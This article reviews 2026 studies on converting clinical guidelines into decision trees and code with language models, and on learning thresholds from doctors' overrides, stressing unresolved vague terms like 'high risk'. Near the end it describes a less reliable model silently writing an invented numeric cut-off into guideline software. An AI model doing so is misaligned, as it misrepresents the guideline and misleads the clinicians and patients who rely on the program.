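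The researchers discarded 827 recommendations that had no concrete condition and action, along with 127 near-duplicates, which left 3,796. GPT-5.4 then checked whether each tree was complete, whether its conditions were clear, whether every branch led to an action, and whether the guideline supported every variable. About a quarter of the trees failed, leaving 2,800. Shen and colleagues don't break the failures down by reason, so we can't tell how many recommendations were removed because they depended on a word like "severe".

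A vague term could also pass these checks. Shen and colleagues' example of a recommendation is to refer patients with severe symptoms for further evaluation. A program can take "severe symptoms" as a yes-or-no input and run without errors, but whoever fills in the input has to judge whether the symptoms are severe.

The researchers ran the programs on invented patients to produce about 10,000 training questions. Half ask for the right action, and the other half are counterfactual questions, which ask what the right action would be if one finding were different. Training on these questions raised the average score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 53 to 59 per cent across four medical benchmarks. Training the same model on raw guideline text lowered its score to 48 per cent.

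Each counterfactual question leaves out a fact about the case, which the model has to infer from the original outcome. As with estimating doctors' thresholds, the outcome doesn't always identify the hidden number, even when the rule is written out in code. In one rule for intensive care units, for example, action starts when the number of patients reaches three times the unit's usual capacity. If a unit has 30 patients and takes no action, its usual capacity could be 12 or 13. If the number of patients then rises to 36, action starts if the capacity is 12 but not if it is 13, so the question has no single right answer.

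Shen and colleagues also tested the trained model on guidelines it hadn't seen. They used 100 invented cases and made two versions of each, one with a changed finding that should alter the action and one with a change that shouldn't. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen on answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from the guideline text without running any code.

| Model | Original case | Change that shouldn't alter the action | Change that should | All |
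|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66% | 61% | 49% | 58.7% |
| Trained on answers from the text | 72% | 67% | 54% | 64.3% |
| MedGuideX | 74% | 70% | 61% | 68.3% |

Code seems to help most when the action should change. But the cases supplied every fact the rule needed, and another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote both the cases and the answer key. The scores therefore measure agreement with that model's reading of the guideline. A vague condition would make the answer key doubtful. For example, nobody could mark an answer about the angina chart right or wrong without first deciding what counts as successful treatment.

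Precise code can also be wrong. One guideline recommendation on collecting urine from children calls for a catheter if the child can't reliably give a clean sample, but the program could recommend both methods. Shen and colleagues found this error by comparing the program with the guideline. Their automatic checks reran the program, which showed that it gave the same answer each time but not that the answer was wrong.

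### Telling a model to be explicit

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their model instructions about vague terms. They collected 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines published between 2020 and 2025. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions. The trees had 42,353 paths in all, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a patient description to fit each path.

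The instructions tell GPT-5.2 to replace vague conditions with "explicit, objective, and clinically actionable criteria", using only the guideline's text and no outside medical knowledge. Where the text is ambiguous, the model should "preserve the ambiguity without speculation". It must also quote the sentences that support each branch.

Telling the model to make vague conditions explicit but not to speculate should work well if a guideline uses "high risk" in one chapter and defines it in another. If the guideline never defines the term, the model can't do both. It also can't easily leave the term as it is, because another instruction bans branches that ask whether a patient already has a given classification, which seems to cover "Is the patient at high risk?"

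GPT-5.2 probably removes any ambiguity that gets into a tree when it writes the patient description. Its instructions require an affirmative sentence wherever the path follows a "yes" and a negative one wherever it follows a "no". If the condition is a numerical range, the description gives a specific value inside or outside it. For a branch that still depends on "high risk", the description would therefore state whether the patient was at high risk.

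Chen and colleagues scored the steps a model took as well as its final decision. A judge model rates how well each step taken by the tested model matches each step in the reference path. A program then aligns the two sequences in order, allowing one step to match several. The score is the smallest average mismatch it can find, so lower is better. Suppose the reference has three steps and the model skips the middle one. If the other two match perfectly and the skipped step is only a 25 per cent match for a neighbouring step the model did take, the mismatches are 0, 75 and 0 per cent, which average 25 per cent. When two people compared pairs of answers, their preferences agreed with this measure 90 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

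The researchers tested 16 models on 7,458 cases. GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely, with a mismatch of 28 per cent, but reached the right decision in only 63 per cent of cases. Qwen3-235B reached the right decision in 76 per cent, with a mismatch of 41 per cent. When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 45 per cent right.

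That second test is closer to a real consultation, so the drop matters to anyone planning to use such a model. But the test measures whether the model requests the right facts in the right order, and still doesn't require a decision about how much risk is too much.

### What full marks would leave open

A model could score 100 per cent on tests like these while applying a very odd cut-off for "high risk". Suppose one model counts a blood clot risk of 1 per cent or more as high, and another uses a cut-off of 5.4 per cent, which came from Cleveland Clinic doctors' survey answers. Both will get every question right if all the test patients have a risk of either 0.3 or 8 per cent, or if the descriptions state whether the patient is at high risk. But in the Cleveland hospitals, the two models would give different advice for about 27 patients in every 100.

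Researchers could measure a model's cut-off with the kind of vignettes they have used on doctors. They would give the model the vague recommendation and a patient with a stated risk, raise the risk from 0.2 to 10 per cent in small steps, and see where the advice changes. This would be easier than working from hospital records because they could invent as many patients as they need at any level of risk.

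The experimenter would also have to vary the wording, since a model's advice might change when the same risk is written as "1 in 50" instead of "2 per cent". The result would show only how the tested version of the model interprets "high risk", which may not match what the panel meant or what doctors do.

### Cases chosen because the guideline was unclear

In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately picked 100 hard cases and classified them by five "grey-zone" criteria, which could overlap.

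| Criterion | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The guideline's recommendation was unclear | 74 |
| Interacting factors ruled out simply applying the standard treatment path | 63 |
| Other illnesses or limits on treatment created a major conflict | 47 |
| Timing or choice of strategy could materially affect what happened later | 45 |
| The records showed a real disagreement between clinicians | 1 |

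Most of these cases are therefore grey because of a problem with the guideline or the patient. Only one is grey because doctors demonstrably disagreed, which would be the most direct evidence of a vague term.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer, tested a system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. Its plans list several possible treatments, the conditions for each, and what to do if those conditions aren't met. One patient was a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needed continuous oxygen and whose lung cancer had probably come back after surgery. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as an option, and named palliative care as the fallback. It also listed the tests that could change the plan. It advised the doctors to go ahead with local treatment if the tests supported it, choose something gentler if they didn't, and stay with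 the cautious option and reassess if doubt remained.

This is a better response to an unclear guideline than a single confident answer. But the plan depends partly on whether the patient's lungs can tolerate radiotherapy, and a doctor still has to judge how much lung function is enough.

Twenty senior doctors wrote the rules used to score treatment plans, six for each of 40 cases, setting out which treatments were acceptable and under what conditions. The rules reflect what experts say they would accept, so they are closer to a stated threshold than a revealed one. Another 250 physicians wrote plans for nine cases each, and each plan was scored from 0 to 100 on how fully it met the rules. Physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with reference material from the system's knowledge base, and 66.3 with the system itself. The gap of about five points between the last two groups is the fairer measure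 of what the system adds, because both had access to the same knowledge.

The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors who used it, even though the system's plans were shorter. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or they may have seen no need to write down every fallback for a decision they had already made. If the second explanation is right, the score partly measures how explicit a plan is. The study used written cases, so it can't show whether the system's plans would have led to better treatment.

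### When doctors overrule the machine

Doctors sometimes override the advice of AI systems used in hospitals, and these overrides are a new kind of record. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to train the system. It cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of drug alerts, depending on the study. Hospitals usually treat such figures as a sign that the software is failing, but Singh and colleagues argue that each override is also informative, because the doctor has looked at a recommendation and preferred something else.

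Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a model to the choices. Here, the probability that a doctor prefers their own action to the recommended one is

σ(β × (value of the doctor's action − value of the recommended action)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and β sets how closely the doctor's choices follow the values. Singh and colleagues make β larger for doctors who are more capable in the relevant field. If the choice is between treating and not treating, the difference in value is the pB − (1 − p)H of the threshold formula, or its negative, so the curve crosses one half at the optimal threshold. With enough overrides at different levels of risk, a researcher could in principle estimate the cut-off for "high risk".

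But doctors override advice for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. Singh and colleagues list five, each of which should lead to a change in a different part of the system.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor knows something the system doesn't | The patient has stopped taking a medicine | Its information about patients |
| Clinical judgement | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Its estimate of the treatment's value |
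| Practical limits | There's no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| A local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's capability |

The paper's greatest concern is overrides that stem from a clinician's inexperience with a treatment. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a good heart failure drug because they've never used it, and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A system that counts every override equally will treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Giving experts' decisions more weight can prevent this if the difference is large enough. If the other 15 clinicians are all experts who accept the advice, each of their decisions must count more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each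 refusal.

The formula doesn't describe these inexperienced clinicians well. A low β makes choices more random, but a clinician choosing completely at random would reject the better option only half the time, and no positive β can take the rate above that. In one of the paper's illustrations, 80 per cent of early-career nurse practitioners override the correct advice. They are consistently avoiding the drug, and the model would need a separate term for that.

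Estimating capability is also circular. The system rates clinicians as more capable when its current estimate of the treatments' values predicts their choices well. Suppose two equally skilled doctors have thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent, and the system's initial estimate is near 5. It will rate the first doctor as more capable and give that doctor's decisions more weight, so its estimate will move less towards 10. Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the trained system against patients' outcomes. That check has the difficulty described in the last section, because doctors may override the advice more often for sicker patients.

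The paper doesn't test the proposal on data. The proposal grew out of work on a live system for managing chronic disease, and Singh and colleagues write that validation is under way.

### How overrides differ from ordinary records

Ordinary records rarely show whether a doctor who didn't prescribe heparin considered it. If software displays a risk of 2 per cent and recommends heparin, and the doctor overrides the recommendation, we know that the doctor was shown both the option and the figure. That makes it a little easier to tell whether the doctor has a high threshold for prescribing or thought the risk was low, although the doctor may not have believed the figure. Changes to a recommendation are even more informative, since a doctor who halves the suggested dose shows that the drug seemed right but the dose seemed too high.

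Acceptances are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without really evaluating them. Suppose the software recommends heparin for 100 patients with a 2 per cent risk. Doctors accept the advice out of habit for 60 of them, think about the other 40, and treat 12 of those. They decide against heparin in 70 per cent of the cases they think about, but the records will show 72 patients treated, which suggests that doctors favour it at this risk. Doctors who see dozens of alerts a day may also dismiss them out of habit, without reading them.

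The advice can also change the judgement that the researcher is trying to measure, as the Cleveland Clinic's calculator seems to have done. Another problem is that responses to the advice show disagreement in only one direction. If software recommends heparin only above 1 per cent, doctors who think the cut-off should be higher will override it, but those who think it should be 0.5 per cent will prescribe heparin without being prompted. A system that learns only from responses to its advice will miss those prescriptions. Singh and colleagues describe a related problem. Once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or reject it, so the system may never receive evidence that the recommendation was right. They suggest occasionally bringing such recommendations back and checking them against guidelines.

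### One branch, two routes

Some guidelines are clear enough to apply without language models or doctors' records. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of treatment after possible exposure to rabies. Touching or feeding an animal is low risk and needs no treatment, a minor scratch calls for vaccination, and a bite calls for vaccination plus antibodies. The guidance defines each level of risk by the type of contact, so a program can apply it as written.

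Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn a guideline into software, and the guideline recommends heparin for inpatients at "high risk" of a clot. The model may find a definition in the text, such as a Padua score of four or more, and use that. If there isn't one, a reliable model will leave "high risk" as a yes-or-no input, and each doctor will keep using their own cut-off. A less reliable model will write in a number, such as "risk of 1 per cent or more", perhaps from another guideline in its training data. This is worse than leaving the gap, because nobody reading the program will be able to tell that the guideline panel never chose that figure.

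Doctors' recorded decisions would supply an explicit cut-off for a vague term, though that cut-off would also reflect any flaws in current practice. Doctors' rejections of the software's recommendations could refine the cut-off later, but they can't provide the first one, because the software needs a cut-off before it can recommend anything.

Chen and colleagues require every branch to come with a supporting quotation. If a cut-off has no supporting quotation, the model has probably invented it, and a person can check this in minutes. The hospital would also get a list of the terms that the guideline leaves undefined, which it could send to the panel or use to look for evidence in its own records. Where the panel left a term open so that patients could decide, the program should stop at that branch and leave the decision to the doctor and patient.
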